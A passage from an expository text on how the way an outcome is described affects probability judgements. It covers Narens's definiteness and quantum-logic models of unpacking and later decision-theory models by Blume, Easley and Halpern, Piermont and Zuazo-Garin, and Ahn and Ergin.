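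For unpacking, Narens reinterprets definiteness as a distortion that depends on the description and is at least as large for a list as for the packed description. The judged probability is the belief in the focal description divided by the sum of that belief and the belief in the alternative. Support is then definiteness multiplied by probability. If "homicide" and "accidental death" each have a definiteness of 1, the definiteness is 1.33 for the list of killers and 1 for the list of times of day.

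Because each description has a fixed definiteness, new evidence can change only the probabilities, which makes the theory stricter than support theory. The odds that people give the list of killers (its judged probability divided by that of the alternative) must therefore stay 1.33 times the odds they give "homicide". The study of college majors counts against this strict version. Packing the other three majors together lost more support when the evidence fitted the focal major well, so the definiteness of the packed remainder cannot have been constant. A decrease from unpacking, such as the one for horses, also requires the list to have a lower definiteness than the packed description, contrary to Narens's assumption.

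Sums below 1 require another factor, because definiteness is the same whether a description is the focal one or the alternative. Lyle Brenner and Yuval Rottenstreich had proposed different support functions for the two roles, and Narens obtains the same formula by multiplying the focal description's belief by this factor. According to Narens, Brenner and Rottenstreich found that opposites summed to less than 1 when people judged the sizes of categories and to more than 1 when they judged similarity. The factor is .82 for the gasoline question and about 1.02 for the version that named both possibilities, but it only describes the effect of the wording and does not predict it.

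### A quantum logic without Hilbert space

Narens's 2017 article compares two alternatives to ordinary events. One uses open sets, and the other has the logic of quantum theory but not its geometry. He argues that psychologists who use Hilbert space have not adequately explained how its lengths and angles arise from psychology. He instead tries to derive the quantum logic from the design of an experiment.

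The experimenter randomly gives half of a large group a question with answers a, b and c, and the other half a question with answers d, e and f. Narens assumes that each person has an answer they would have given to the other question. Those who choose c would have chosen d, and those who choose d would have chosen c. Some people who choose a would have chosen e and others f, and the same is true of those who choose b.

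Each answer becomes a proposition made up of that answer and all the answers that the people who chose it would have given to the other question. The proposition for a contains a, e and f, the one for e contains e, a and b, and the one for f contains f, a and b. The proposition "e or f" contains a, b, e and f, which includes the whole proposition for a, so "a and (e or f)" is the same as a. But only the empty proposition is contained in both a and e, or in both a and f, so "(a and e) or (a and f)" is empty. In ordinary logic the two expressions are always equal. Narens proves that the propositions obey the law that defines quantum logic.

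Every person has a fixed answer to both questions, and the only uncertainty comes from the random assignment. The probability of a proposition is therefore the share of people who chose the answers in it, with no interference involved.

Narens does not apply this model to unpacking, although most unpacking experiments have the same design. Suppose one group chooses between "Democrat" and "non-Democrat", and another between "Democrat" and "Independent or Republican". If everyone who picks "Democrat" in one version would also pick it in the other, the two shares can differ only by chance. A reliable difference of 5 percentage points would mean that at least 5% of people would have answered differently in the other version. The model can represent such changes but does not explain them, and like the GTR model it applies to choices, not stated probabilities.

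*Topological and Orthomodular Modeling of Context in Behavioral Science* concludes that few other event structures are likely to be useful. It reports that results from lattice theory, which studies such structures, suggest that a workable theory must either keep the distributive law, which open sets obey and quantum propositions break, or obey the laws of quantum logic. A more general structure would lose much of what makes probabilities add.

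### Models that start from statements

As of late 2026, only Narens, and Aerts and colleagues, seem to have studied unpacking with a non-Hilbert generalisation of probability. Some economists have reached similar ideas with ordinary probability by giving each person a private set of possibilities.

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) prove that if a person's choices among described options satisfy certain axioms, one can construct possibilities, outcomes, probabilities and utilities under which the person maximises expected utility. The theory accommodates framing effects because two descriptions of the same option may correspond to different outcomes in the set constructed for that person.

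*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) shows how to infer a person's private possibilities from bets. A person perceives that statement A implies statement B if a bet that wins when B is true never becomes more attractive to them when it also wins if A is true. The paper's example is the Linda problem. People who judge "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller" would presumably pay more for a bet that wins if either statement is true than for one that wins only if the shorter statement is true. If so, their private set contains a possibility in which only the longer statement is true.

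The same method could test Narens's assumption about lists. If "homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance" brings to mind every case that "homicide" does, a bet that pays on either description should be worth no more than a bet on the list alone. If an atypical list replaces some cases with others, a bet that pays on either description should be worth more than a bet on just one of them. The test is difficult because people who see both descriptions together may realise that they mean the same thing.

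David Ahn and Haluk Ergin's *Framing Contingencies* (2010), which *Language-based Decisions* (2021) cites, comes closest to a theory of unpacking. In their model, a description divides the possibilities into cells, each cell has a weight, and a cell's probability is its weight divided by the total. If homicide has a weight of 15 and accidental death 60, homicide has a probability of .20. If the description instead splits homicide into two kinds by killer, each with a weight of 10, the probability of homicide rises to 20/80, or .25. The probabilities within one description sum to 1, but they can change when the description does. The weights have the same role as support and, like support, must be measured separately before they can explain the judgements.
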